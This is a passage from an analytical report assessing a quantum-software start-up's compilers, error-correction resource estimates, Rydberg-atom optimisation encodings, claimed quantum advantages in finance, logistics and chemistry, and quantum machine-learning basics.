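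All these results come from simulations on a laptop. The success rates come from a formula that lowers a gate's fidelity according to its duration and the heat in the trap. This is a reasonable way to compare compilers, but the real gain could be quite different if the formula gets the heating wrong. The results hardly changed when the team varied the weights in its search, weighting a shuttle 100 to 100,000 times as heavily as a step within a trap. That is good evidence that the results don't depend on one lucky choice of weights, although it doesn't test the model of the machine.

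S-SYNC also assumes that gates can run in any trap, but Helios brings ions in pairs to special gate zones. Zhu and Wang acknowledge in a later paper with the same colleagues that current machines' lasers can reach ions only in particular regions. S-SYNC would therefore need changes before it could run on a machine like Helios.

### BOSS and MUSS-TI

The team's two other compilers are for different designs of ion machine. *BOSS* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is for a machine with a single long chain of ions that moves back and forth under a fixed set of lasers. The lasers reach 16 or 32 ions at a time. BOSS groups the gates into blocks that each involve no more ions than the lasers can reach, then uses SWAPs and shuttles to bring each block's ions together under the lasers. The machine can then run the whole block without moving the chain.

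In simulations, this reduced the number of shuttles by about a sixth on average, compared with an earlier compiler for the same design. For a program that calculates square roots, the number fell from 76 to 3. But for random circuits, it rose from 65 to 106 with 16 ions under the lasers, and from 11 to 21 with 32. BOSS's regrouping added shuttles here because the gates in these circuits connected only ions that were already close together. The older compiler therefore needed no SWAPs and only had to schedule the chain's moves.

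*MUSS-TI* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the later paper, in which the team discusses the reach of the lasers, describes a compiler for separate ion modules connected by optical fibre. Each module has zones for storing ions, running gates and linking ions to other modules. The compiler manages these zones much as an ordinary computer manages its memory. When a zone is full, the compiler moves out the ion that has gone unused for longest. If a qubit will soon need many gates with ions in another module, the compiler swaps its state across the fibre once instead of using the fibre for each gate.

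MUSS-TI needed 41.74% fewer shuttles than existing compilers for circuits of 30 to 32 qubits, 73.38% fewer for 117 to 128 qubits, and 59.82% fewer for 256 to 299. These results are also simulated. For the two larger groups, Wu and colleagues ran MUSS-TI on modules with fibre links and the other compilers on an ordinary grid without them, so part of the reduction comes from the machine rather than the compiler. The reduction also depends on the assumption that a gate over the fibre takes 200 microseconds and works 99% of the time.

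A better compiler could make some programs usable, but it can't do so for programs that are far too long for the hardware. In the paper's results for small circuits on a grid of four traps, MUSS-TI raised the estimated success rate of a 32-qubit adder from 0.08%, with the method by Dai and colleagues, to 13%. It also made the 32-qubit Fourier transform about 90 times as likely to succeed, but only from 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5.9 × 10⁻¹³, which is still practically zero.

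### How much a cross-platform layer can share

PhanCode Transition wants one software stack for several kinds of machine. A large part of a compiler can be the same for all of them. According to both the survey and Schmid and colleagues, the programming language, the record of which gates must wait for which, and most of the translation and simplification depend little on the hardware, while placement, routing and scheduling depend on it heavily.

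In one example from the survey, a compiler that Kreppel and colleagues wrote for a particular type of ion machine produced up to 5.1 times fewer gates than Pytket, Quantinuum's general toolkit, and up to 2.2 times fewer than IBM's Qiskit. These are best-case figures. If a program took 1,000 two-qubit gates with the special compiler and 2,200 with a general one, its chance of running without an error at 99.9% fidelity per gate would be 37% with the first and 11% with the second.

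This is a weaker argument against a cross-platform product than it seems, because Kreppel and colleagues built their compiler on Pytket. They used the general toolkit for much of the compilation, then removed its SWAP gates and had the machine physically exchange the ions instead. A company could similarly combine a shared front end with a special back end for each machine. Its programs would then lose little performance, but writing back ends for four kinds of hardware and updating them as the machines change would be a lot of work for a start-up with a seed round.

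Some of the methods can also carry over. S-SYNC uses a fixed map to represent ion movement as a routing problem on a chip, and Bach and colleagues have used a similar map to adapt an existing routing method from superconducting machines to ions. Developers can then reuse the search and mainly have to replace the map, the rules and the penalty for each operation. This is probably the best technical argument that this particular team could build a cross-platform compiler.

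The shared and special parts aren't fully separate, though. Some neutral-atom machines have a native three-qubit gate. A shared translator that breaks everything down into two-qubit gates would lose this advantage before the program reached the neutral-atom back end.

A more serious objection is that the best compiler and the best machine depend on each other. Schmid and colleagues compiled a 41-qubit circuit for ions in a line and varied the zones where gates take place. Adding a second zone increased the number of SWAPs by about a third when each zone held two ions, but reduced it by a third when each held ten ions, which the lasers could address individually. The increase may be partly due to a weakness in the compiler, but its developers would have to work with the machine's builders to find out. Schmid and colleagues conclude that hardware and software teams have to design their systems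 together. Hardware companies can do this in-house, but PhanCode Transition has not named a hardware partner.

On the other hand, only software that covers several machines can help customers choose among them. In simulations by Murali and colleagues, a program for calculating square roots had up to 7,000 times higher fidelity on a grid of ion traps than on a line, while the Fourier transform had up to four times higher fidelity on the line. Few customers could predict these differences on their own.

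Comparing different kinds of hardware is harder still. According to the survey, current benchmark collections don't allow fair comparisons because the machines differ so much in speed, in how their qubits are connected and in how long the qubits keep their states. PhanCode Transition would have to solve this problem to deliver the computing power it says industry will be able to "evaluate".

### What a decoder receives

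On a machine that corrects errors, the compiler must also place, route and schedule logical qubits as whole blocks, and fit the repeated error checks into the schedule.

A simple example of checks comes from a code that protects one bit against flips by storing it in three qubits. One check tests whether qubits 1 and 2 match, and another tests whether qubits 2 and 3 match. If only the first check fails, qubit 1 has probably flipped. If only the second fails, it was probably qubit 3, and if both fail, it was probably qubit 2. The list of check results is called the syndrome.

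The checks can be wrong too. If a check fails in one cycle and passes again in the next, while nothing else changes, the cause is probably a faulty measurement rather than a flipped qubit. Decoders therefore look at how the results change over many cycles.

Before a computation starts, the software that connects a machine to a decoder has to supply a list of which errors would change which checks, and how likely each error is. During the computation, it has to supply one bit per check in every cycle. A neutral-atom machine may also be able to report that an atom is missing, which helps a great deal because it shows where the error is. The decoder returns a correction. The machine rarely has to apply it physically, because software can usually record it and reinterpret later measurements.

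The decoder has to process check results as fast as the machine produces them. If a cycle takes 1 microsecond and the decoder needs 1.1 microseconds to process it, the decoder is a tenth of a second behind after a million cycles. The delay matters most for T gates, which usually include a step that depends on a corrected measurement. While the machine waits for the decoder, it keeps producing new check results, and the backlog grows.

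This interface should be easier to share between machines than routing, since a syndrome is a list of bits on any hardware. The error probabilities still have to come from the individual machine, and the checks run very differently on different hardware. On ion machines, reading out one ion disturbs others in the same group, so the machine first has to isolate it by moving ions. Some compilers reduce this movement by shuttling only the ions used for checks, or only those holding data.

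The way to perform gates between logical qubits also depends on the hardware. On a chip with fixed qubits, the usual method is lattice surgery, which temporarily joins two neighbouring blocks by measuring checks along their border. Ion machines can instead bring two blocks together and, with suitable codes, apply a gate to each pair of corresponding ions. A compiler that supported only lattice surgery could not use this second method.

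Zhu and colleagues write that most error-correction compilers are for superconducting machines and can't be applied directly to other kinds. They see this as an opportunity, one that matches the company's plan for a layer that supports fault-tolerant operation. But S-SYNC, BOSS and MUSS-TI all work with unprotected physical qubits, so they are not evidence that the team has built such a layer.

### How many qubits a program needs

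A resource estimate starts with the program. If the program needs 100 logical qubits for 100 million error-correction cycles, there are 100 × 10⁸ = 10¹⁰ opportunities for a logical error. If the user will accept a 1% chance of failure, the error rate per logical qubit per cycle can be at most about 10⁻¹².

The next step is to choose a code that is strong enough. For the surface code, a common approximation is

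p_L ≈ 0.1(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p_L is the logical error rate, p is the error rate of the physical operations, p_th is the threshold of about 1%, and d is the distance. The exponent is the smallest number of physical errors that can mislead the decoder. A code of distance 21 corrects any 10 errors, for example, so it takes at least 11 to cause a failure.

With p = 0.001 and p_th = 0.01, the ratio in the brackets is 1/10. The error has to fall to 10⁻¹² = 0.1 × (1/10)¹¹, so (d+1)/2 = 11 and d = 21. A surface-code block has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, so at distance 21 each logical qubit needs 441 + 440 = 881 physical qubits.

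The result depends strongly on the quality of the hardware. For the same target of 10⁻¹², the formula gives:

| Physical error rate | Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73 | 10,657 |
| 0.2% | 31 | 1,921 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 881 |
| 0.05% | 17 | 577 |

Halving the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1% cuts the number of qubits needed by more than half, while halving it again cuts the number by only about a third. A machine needs the most qubits when its error rate is just below the threshold. The formula is only a rough guide because its factor of 0.1 comes from a fit and it assumes that errors occur independently, while real machines sometimes have bursts of related errors.

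The 100 logical qubits in the example need 88,100 physical qubits, at 881 each. A full estimate also includes the physical qubits needed for lattice surgery and for producing magic states, which the machine consumes to perform T gates. These additions can easily take as many physical qubits as the data.

The estimate also includes running time. At 1 microsecond per cycle, a realistic figure for superconducting chips, 100 million cycles take 100 seconds. If the program has a million T gates, the machine must produce a magic state every 100 microseconds on average to avoid waiting. On a slower machine with a hypothetical cycle time of 10 milliseconds, the same program would take more than 11 days. A customer comparing the two machines would need both the running time and the qubit count, since a slower machine with better qubits might need far fewer of them.

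Newer codes can greatly reduce the number of qubits. The colour code that Lavasani and colleagues ran on Helios used 73 ions at distance 7, where a surface code would use 97. Quantum LDPC codes can reduce the number further by storing several logical qubits in the same block. The best-known example, the "gross" code that IBM researchers published in 2024, has distance 12 and stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, or 24 for each. A surface code of the same distance needs 287 for each, about 12 times as many. Distance 12 would not be enough for a target of 10⁻¹² at a physical error rate of 0.1%, so a program like the one in the example would need a larger code of this type.

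The saving makes the wiring and software more complex. In the gross code, every qubit needs links to six others, some of them far away on the chip, whereas the surface code needs at most four links per qubit, all to close neighbours. Machines that can move their qubits don't need the extra wires, but the extra movement takes time in every cycle. It is also harder to run a gate on one logical qubit without affecting the others in its block. An estimate for such a code therefore has to include a detailed schedule, and just multiplying the number of logical qubits by 24 would give a total that is far too low.

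## Quantum programs for optimisation, finance and materials

A compiler is only worth paying for if customers have programs to compile. Of the fields PhanCode Transition names, finance and logistics would mostly involve optimisation problems. Materials and biomedicine also involve simulating molecules, for which the case for quantum computers is much stronger.

### Turning a business problem into a cost function

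Suppose a phone company has five sites for radio masts along a road. Masts on neighbouring sites interfere with each other, and the company wants to use as many sites as possible without interference. If each site is a point and a link joins each pair that conflicts, the task is to find the largest set of points with no links between them. Mathematicians call this the maximum independent set problem.

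To write it as a quantum program, a developer gives each site a yes-or-no variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the site gets a mast and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then writes a cost function, a formula that has its lowest value for the best answer:

C = −(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) + 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅)

Each mast lowers the cost by 1 and each conflict raises it by 2.

| Sites with masts | Masts | Conflicts | Cost |
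|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All five | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The best choice is sites 1, 3 and 5. An answer with a conflict can never be the best, because removing one of the two conflicting masts loses 1 point and avoids a penalty of at least 2.

The developer then maps the variables to the hardware and runs the program many times. An ordinary computer checks the results, which is easy because it only has to count masts and conflicts. Proving that no better answer exists is generally as hard as the original problem, although this example has only 32 combinations to try. For a large problem, the practical test is whether the quantum computer's answer beats the best one that ordinary software finds in the same time.

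For the bank in the earlier example, which has to choose 50 investments out of 500, the cost function could be

C = −Σ rᵢxᵢ + λ Σ sᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + P(Σ xᵢ − 50)²

Here rᵢ is the expected return of an investment, sᵢⱼ measures how strongly two investments rise and fall together, and λ represents how much the bank dislikes risk. The last term penalises choosing more or fewer than 50 investments. Multiplying out the square links every pair of variables, and these 124,750 links are a serious problem for the hardware.

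### Atoms that enforce the rule

Neutral atoms can represent the mast problem almost directly. The review *Many-Body Physics with Rydberg Atoms* (2026) describes how each point becomes an atom, with linked points becoming atoms placed close together. A laser can lift an atom from its lowest-energy state, which stands for 0, to a highly excited Rydberg state, which stands for 1. Two nearby atoms in Rydberg states repel each other strongly, so once one is excited, exciting its neighbour would take more energy than the laser supplies, and the neighbour stays at 0. Physicists call this the Rydberg blockade.

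The five atoms could be placed in a line, 5 micrometres apart, with a blockade that reaches 7 micrometres (illustrative figures). Only neighbours then block each other. The interaction falls with the sixth power of the distance, so it is 64 times weaker between atoms two places apart, at 10 micrometres, than between neighbours. The blockade acts as the penalty in the cost function. With the right laser frequency, each excited atom lowers the total energy, which acts as the reward for each mast.

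In quantum annealing, the machine starts with all atoms at 0 and gradually changes the laser until the atoms' energy matches the cost function. If the change is slow enough, the atoms stay in their lowest-energy state and end up as 1-0-1-0-1, the best answer. For hard problems, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the atoms pick up errors during the run.

Gate-based machines often use the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) instead. It alternates gates that apply the cost function with gates that mix the candidate answers, while an ordinary computer adjusts the gates' angles. Each round needs a two-qubit gate for every link, so one round of the bank's problem would take 124,750. At 99.9% fidelity, the chance that all of these gates work is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

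### Extra atoms for distant links

The blockade only links atoms that are close together, and few business problems fit that pattern. Liu Jinguo, one of the company's chief scientists, helped to develop a general solution. The method in *Quantum optimization with arbitrary connectivity using Rydberg atom arrays* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) represents each variable as a chain of atoms. Neighbours in the chain block each other, so it settles into the pattern 1-0-1-0 or 0-1-0-1, and the first atom gives the variable's value. Each chain crosses every other chain once. At each crossing, a cluster of seven or eight atoms either enforces the rule between the two variables or lets the chains cross without affecting each other.

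This method needs at most about 4N² atoms for N variables. The paper's example has five points in groups of two and three, with every point in one group linked to every point in the other. The full encoding takes 92 atoms, and removing the unnecessary ones leaves 9. The bank's problem would probably simplify much less because all its variables are linked, and it could need up to a million atoms. QuEra's Aquila machine has 256 atoms, enough for about eight fully linked variables under the 4N² formula.

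The 2022 work tested the encoding only in simulations of small problems. The encoding is harder to run on a real machine, because the interaction between atoms doesn't stop sharply at the blockade radius. On the square grid that Nguyen and colleagues used, the farthest atoms that should block each other interact only eight times as strongly as the closest ones that shouldn't. *Encoding computationally hard problems in triangular Rydberg atom arrays* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has Liu as senior author, raised this ratio to 27 with a triangular grid.

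In simulations of the same five-point problem, the triangular grid reduced violations of the blockade rule nearly a hundredfold, but it can need twice as many atoms, up to about 8n² for n variables. Pan and colleagues calculate that a 6,100-atom array would have no violations in about 54% of runs, so users could discard the others. That looks optimistic because the calculation allows for one possible violation per atom, while the simulated rate is per link. With two links per atom, the share would be about 30%. The calculation also leaves out other kinds of error.

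The same paper casts doubt on the best-known result in the field, a 2022 experiment published in *Science*. Liu co-wrote both papers. The experiment used up to 289 atoms and reported signs of a quantum speed-up over simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes to an answer and accepts worse answers less often as it runs. Pan and colleagues find the speed-up "not completely convincing", partly because many of the atoms' raw answers broke the problem's rules and ordinary software had to repair them.

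The extra atoms can also help to correct errors. Byun, Klaver and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Corrected Quantum Optimization via Rydberg Atom Array Embeddings*, arrange the atoms in small overlapping groups, each of which should have exactly one excited atom. If a group has none or several, there has been an error, and a decoder uses the surrounding atoms to infer the most likely correction. On Aquila, with up to 107 atoms, the method recovered the exact best answer at an average rate of at least 8%, even in cases where the raw results and a standard repair method never found it. The decoder works on the final measurements, so this is classical error correction and doesn't protect the qubits during the run. The team includes employees of QuEra and of ParityQC, an Austrian company that develops such encodings.

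### Tensor networks as a classical rival

Liu has also worked on tensor networks, a strong classical competitor to these machines. A tensor network breaks a large calculation into small tables of numbers that share variables, which a computer then combines one by one.

The mast problem shows how this saves work. A mast can only follow an empty site, so a program going along the road needs to keep only two numbers: the most masts so far if the current site is empty, and the most if it has a mast.

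| Site | Most masts if the site is empty | Most masts if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |

The program finds the answer, 3, without listing the 32 combinations. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) show in *Computing Solution Space Properties of Combinatorial Optimization Problems via Generic Tensor Networks* that the same procedure can answer other questions if the developer changes the arithmetic. Adding the possibilities instead of taking the larger one counts the allowed choices, of which there are 13 here. Another change lists them.

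The amount of computation grows exponentially with the treewidth, a measure of how many variables the program has to keep track of at once. A line has a treewidth of 1. A 20-by-20 grid with links between neighbours has a treewidth of 20, so the largest tables have around a million entries, even though the grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. The bank's fully linked problem has a treewidth of 499, which is far too large for this method, so the bank would use other classical software.

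Flat layouts with short links suit atom arrays best, but they also suit tensor networks, a classical method. Researchers used these classical calculations to select hard cases for the 289-atom experiment and evaluate its results. An array of a few hundred atoms is therefore a useful test of the hardware, but a customer with such a problem may not need it. The company has someone who knows how to compare the quantum and classical approaches.

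### Tests against the best classical software

Heuristic solvers, quantum or classical, don't find the best answer every time. Researchers therefore compare the time to solution, which is how long a solver needs to find the target answer with 99% probability:

T = t × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

Here t is the time for one run and p is its chance of success. If a run takes 0.8 seconds and succeeds 20% of the time, T is about 16.5 seconds. T depends heavily on what t includes.

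*Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a claim that a D-Wave quantum annealer's running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of a classical method. The original work counted only the annealing, which took 0.5 to 27 microseconds, and left out reading the result, which took about 200 microseconds. When Tuziemski and colleagues counted the full runtime, it was nearly the same for all problem sizes in the experiment, and the evidence for better scaling disappeared. They estimate that a future annealer might overtake their classical solver at around 100,000 variables, provided its readout stays fast and classical hardware doesn't improve.

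They also examined a claimed advantage for BF-DCQO, a method from the German company Kipu Quantum that combines short quantum circuits with classical search. The reported time left out some overheads, including about 1.6 seconds for the classical part. A better classical solver removed the advantage even under the original timing rules.

*The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization* (Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues, 2026) describes Kipu's next, much stricter test, which ran 20 problems with 156 variables each on IBM's Heron chips. Kipu's hybrid solver starts with simulated annealing, runs a quantum circuit and then improves the result with another classical search. The paper compares it with other solvers, including parallel tempering, which runs many searches at different levels of randomness and swaps solutions between them. The classical solvers discussed below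 ran on a 64-core server.

| Solver | Average time to solution, sparser problems | Average time to solution, denser problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid quantum solver | 13.7 s | 24.6 s |
| Simulated annealing | 45.7 s | 46.3 s |
| Parallel tempering | 1.9 s | 2.1 s |

The quantum solver was faster than simulated annealing but about 7 to 12 times slower than parallel tempering. The team also built the problems around the chip's wiring, which suited the quantum computer. The timing left out several seconds for preparing each circuit and sending data, as well as similar delays for the classical solvers.

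Chandarana and colleagues state that their results don't establish a quantum advantage. They also didn't test the method with a classical step in place of the quantum one, so it is unclear how much the quantum step contributed. The average quality of the answers rose from about 97% to 98% of the target during the quantum step and to 99.4% during the final classical search.

Other recent experiments are mainly tests of the hardware. In *Quantum Approximate Optimization via Noise-Directed Adaptive Warm-Starting*, Maciejewski, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) improved the results of a QAOA-type method on 100-qubit problems compared with another version of the quantum method. They name noise and the limited number of qubits as obstacles to a quantum advantage.

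### How slow gates can cancel a quadratic speed-up

Better hardware will help, but much of the theory supports only a modest gain. Grover's algorithm offers a quadratic speed-up, cutting N steps to about √N (a trillion to a million, for example), but each quantum step takes far longer than a classical one.

In the test by Chandarana and colleagues, simulated annealing tried about 1.5 billion changes a second on one server, so a classical step takes roughly a nanosecond. A Grover step has to calculate the whole cost function on error-corrected qubits, then undo the calculation. If this takes 100 layers of gates at 10 microseconds each, a step takes a millisecond, a million times longer. With these illustrative figures, the two running times are equal when √N × 10⁻³ = N × 10⁻⁹, which gives N = 10¹² and a running time of 1,000 seconds.

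The customer could also rent more servers. A thousand servers search a thousand times as fast as one, but a thousand quantum computers running Grover's algorithm search only about 32 times as fast as one. The table gives the running time at which a single quantum computer catches up.

| Quantum speed-up | Against one server | Against 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (√N steps) | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
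| Cubic (N^(1/3) steps) | 1 second | 32 seconds |
| Quartic (N^(1/4) steps) | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |

Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google made this argument in 2021 and advised researchers to look for larger speed-ups.

In *Hardware-Efficient Rydberg Atomic Quantum Solvers for NP Problems* (2025), Cao and the Fudan physicist Li Xiaopeng designed a Grover-based solver for neutral atoms. The number of atoms it needs grows only linearly with the size of the problem, a big improvement on the quadratic encodings. It takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n variables, which Cao and Li compare with the 2ⁿ steps a classical computer would need to try every candidate. Good classical software doesn't try every candidate, and the best known exact classical algorithm for the maximum independent set problem takes about 1.2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, this is around 80 million steps, while the Grover-based solver takes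 about 10¹⁵.

One of several good replies to this argument is that quantum computers can also speed up more efficient classical searches. Ashley Montanaro, a co-founder of the British company Phasecraft, has shown how to do this for methods that rule out whole groups of candidates at once. The speedup is still at most roughly quadratic, but it applies to a much better classical method.

The catch-up time for a quadratic speed-up falls with the square of the quantum step time, so gates that made each step ten times as fast would reduce it from 11.6 days to under three hours. *Constraint-oriented biased quantum search for general constrained combinatorial optimization problems* (2025) finds that a quantum search could beat the commercial solvers Gurobi and Hexaly, in some cases by a factor of up to 1,000, if each gate takes 6.5 nanoseconds. The team calculated the quantum times without running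 the algorithm on a quantum computer. On a surface-code machine with cycles of 1 microsecond, a logical gate at distance 21 would take around 21 microseconds, more than 3,000 times as long, which would cancel even the largest of these gains.

Larger speed-ups would change the calculation most. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) collects the evidence for them. One candidate is QAOA on satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets a long list of conditions. The evidence is strongest for problems with about as many conditions as they can have and still be solvable, which are the hardest for classical methods.

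Another candidate is LABS, a problem from radar design. In noiseless simulations that Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues published in 2024, each extra variable multiplied the running time of QAOA combined with a Grover-type search by about 1.21, compared with 1.34 for the best classical heuristic. The quantum method scaled better than any other known method in their comparison, but its gain over the heuristic was a little less than quadratic. The simulations went up to 40 variables, so the trend might not hold for larger problems.

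*A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer and Gil-Fuster, 2026) proves that, for a specially structured optimisation problem, a quantum algorithm gets closer to the best answer than any classical algorithm can in a reasonable time. The quantum algorithm turns the problem into one of correcting errors in a code. In the problem studied, an algorithm can get information about the rules only by checking whether particular items are allowed. The proof doesn't directly apply to a delivery company, which can read all its rules.

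The need for special structure now has firmer support. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which says that exponential savings in how often an algorithm reads its input require structure. Quantum optimisation could still be useful, but a company has to find customers whose problems have the right structure and can't expect an exponential gain on every hard problem they bring.

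### Finance and logistics

Banks have run experiments to test the idea. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran QAOA on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, using 97 physical qubits and 2,132 two-qubit gates. This is good progress in error correction, but a laptop can check all 4,096 possible answers to a problem with 12 yes-or-no variables in a fraction of a second. The researchers say they did not establish fault tolerance for the full computation.

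The same team ran HHL, an algorithm for solving large systems of linear equations, which are common in finance. HHL encodes the solution in the amplitudes of the qubits. Reading out every number would take enough runs to cancel the speed-up, so HHL suits only customers who need a summary of the solution, such as an average.

Quantum computers might also help price derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how other prices move. Banks simulate many random price movements and average the payoffs. Making the result ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many simulations, whereas a quantum method needs only ten times as many steps. This quadratic speed-up runs into the same problem as before. Shouvanik Chakrabarti and colleagues, from Goldman Sachs and IBM among others, estimated in 2021 that a useful case would take 8,000 logical qubits and 54 million successive layers of T gates.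 To beat existing methods, the program would have to finish in about a second, or 19 nanoseconds per layer. Even at one layer per microsecond, it would take 54 seconds.

A typical problem in logistics is to assign facilities to locations so that goods travel as little as possible. In *A Unified Local Light-shifts Encoding For Solving Optimization Problems*, Goswami and Schmelcher (2026) use one variable for every pair of facility and location, so 30 facilities and 30 locations need 900 variables. They adjust the laser light on each atom separately, which avoids the extra atoms that the blockade method needs. Their examples have only three to five variables, enough to assign at most two facilities to two locations, which can be done in only two ways.

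Classical software can already handle route-planning problems with tens of thousands of cities, and its answers are often good enough for business decisions, according to *From Promise to Practice* (2026). A quantum computer would have to improve on those answers or find them more cheaply. The review predicts only modest gains from quantum optimisation. On the published evidence, PhanCode Transition has no potential customer in finance or logistics who would save money by using a quantum computer today.

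### Materials, molecules and medicine

The case for simulating materials is stronger because the problem is quantum-mechanical. An ordinary computer generally needs exponentially many numbers to describe the electrons in a material, as it does for entangled qubits. A quantum computer can represent the electrons with a number of qubits that grows roughly in proportion to the size of the system.

In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed how a quantum computer can simulate the way a system of interacting quantum particles changes over time. The program divides the time into short steps and applies a small gate for every pair of interacting particles in each step. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the number of particles and the length of time. If an ordinary computer could do the same for every quantum system, it could also efficiently simulate any quantum computer, which most experts consider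 impossible. No comparable argument exists for optimisation, and most experts doubt that quantum computers can solve the hardest optimisation problems efficiently.

A simple model of a magnet, a 10-by-10 grid of spins that behave like tiny magnets, has 180 links between neighbouring spins. With one two-qubit gate per link in each time step, simulating 20 steps takes 3,600 gates. At 99.9% fidelity per gate, about 2.7% of runs would be free of errors. That share is low, but far higher than for the bank's problem, and researchers can partly correct the averages by measuring how noise affects them.

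This explains why many recent claims of quantum advantage involve models of materials. On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the Finnish software company Algorithmiq announced an advantage in simulating a material with an uneven structure. They say they can establish trust in the result without comparing it with a classical calculation. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes two other claims from the same day and a public tracker where researchers can challenge them using classical methods. One of those claims came from the sampling experiment with the University of Chicago. Within weeks, a classical simulation had eliminated the advantage of that experiment's original version. The Algorithmiq claim should therefore be treated as provisional until specialists in classical simulation have had time to challenge it.

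Tensor networks, a classical method, are again a serious rival to quantum computers. Hernández (2026) reports in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that a classical calculation was more accurate than a quantum annealer for some spin glasses, magnetic materials whose spins pull one another in conflicting directions. There are strong theoretical reasons to think some quantum systems are hard to simulate on classical computers, but they don't establish that a particular material is one of those systems.

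Companies can also be vague about what they are comparing. The University of Bristol's *Quantum computing a step closer to solving real-world challenges* credits Phasecraft with making the simulation of materials "millions of times more efficient", but gives no problem size or classical result. The improvement is presumably over earlier quantum algorithms, and a quantum program made a million times more efficient can still perform worse than a program on an ordinary computer.

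Chemists usually want to know a molecule's lowest energy, which helps predict how it reacts. Finding this energy is harder than following how the molecule changes over time. The standard quantum method, phase estimation, needs a starting state that already resembles the right answer. If the resemblance is close enough to give a 10% chance of success, the program has to run about ten times on average, but at one in a billion the method is useless. Seunghoon Lee and colleagues examined this problem in 2023 and found no clear evidence of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry in general, though they didn't rule out smaller but still valuable gains.

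The usual benchmark is FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that calculating its energy would take about 4 million physical qubits and just under four days, assuming an error rate of 0.1% and 1 microsecond per cycle. The program would need more than 5 billion Toffoli gates, three-qubit gates that typically require four T gates each. The July experiment by IBM and Chicago used 468 T gates. Later algorithms need fewer gates, but the calculation remains far beyond today's machines.

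Medical applications have the same limits and some additional ones. Goswami and Schmelcher give a cost function for protein folding that rewards contacts between water-repelling parts of the chain. They call it a toy model, and it leaves out most of the chemistry. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already predicts many protein structures accurately on ordinary computers, so a quantum method would have to improve on that.

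Calculating how tightly a drug binds to its target is a better fit, because an energy error of only 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the predicted binding strength tenfold at room temperature. But most drug molecules don't have the strongly entangled electrons that make FeMoco difficult, and classical approximations often work well for them. The molecules also move, so chemists have to average over many arrangements of the drug, the protein and the surrounding water. If each energy took four days to calculate, a single quantum computer would need about 11 years for a thousand arrangements.

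## Whether quantum computers can improve machine learning

PhanCode Transition also lists "AI model optimisation" among the uses of its software. At least four kinds of work would fit that phrase. A quantum circuit could be the model itself, with adjustable angles in place of a neural network's weights. A quantum computer could speed up the linear algebra inside an ordinary model, or produce random samples that ordinary computers can't. It could also generate data about molecules and materials for training ordinary AI.

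More modestly, the plan could also mean using quantum computers to choose a model's settings or decide which of its weights to delete. These are combinatorial optimisation problems like the bank's, and quantum computers would again have to compete with strong classical methods.

Much of Wang Xin's published work on machine learning is about circuits as models. Several of those papers are about their limits.

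### Training a circuit

Training a circuit on data works much like the Paddle Quantum example, except that the circuit first has to take in the data. Suppose a model with one qubit has to sort sensor readings into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each round has four steps:

1. **Encode the data.** The qubit starts in |0⟩, and a gate rotates it by an angle equal to the reading x.
2. **Apply the adjustable gates.** Here there is only one, which rotates the qubit by a further angle θ.
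3. **Measure.** The software counts a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1, and averages over many runs. The average approaches f = cos(x + θ).
4. **Update.** An ordinary computer compares f with the correct label and changes θ to reduce the error.

For a reading of 0.5 with the label −1, and with θ starting at 1, the output f is cos 1.5, or about 0.07, and the squared error is about 1.15. The slope of the error is 2 × (f + 1) × f′, or about −2.14. Because the slope is negative, θ should increase. Increasing it by 0.2 times the size of the slope brings θ to about 1.43, which changes the output to −0.35 and reduces the error to 0.42.

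Chen and colleagues write the general version as f(θ) = Tr[O U(θ) ρ U†(θ)], where ρ is the encoded input, U(θ) is the circuit with angles θ, and O is the measured quantity. The training loop stays the same.

The one-qubit model can produce only a single wave, cos(x + θ). Encoding x several times, with adjustable gates in between, adds waves of higher frequency. In 2022 Wang, Yao Hongshun (PhanCode Transition's chief executive) and two colleagues proved that one qubit used this way can approximate any reasonable function of a single variable. They also found that it has difficulty with functions of several variables. The result is about which functions a circuit can represent, and is not a reason to use a quantum computer, since a laptop can easily simulate one qubit.

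### Finding the slope on a real machine

Paddle Quantum can calculate slopes directly when it simulates a circuit. On a real machine, software can't see the amplitudes. It can use the parameter-shift rule instead:

f′(θ) = [f(θ + π/2) − f(θ − π/2)]/2

For f = cos θ, the two readings are cos(θ + π/2) = −sin θ and cos(θ − π/2) = sin θ. Half their difference is −sin θ, the correct slope. The rule is exact for the usual rotation gates because, when only one gate's angle θ varies, the output has the form a + b cos θ + c sin θ.

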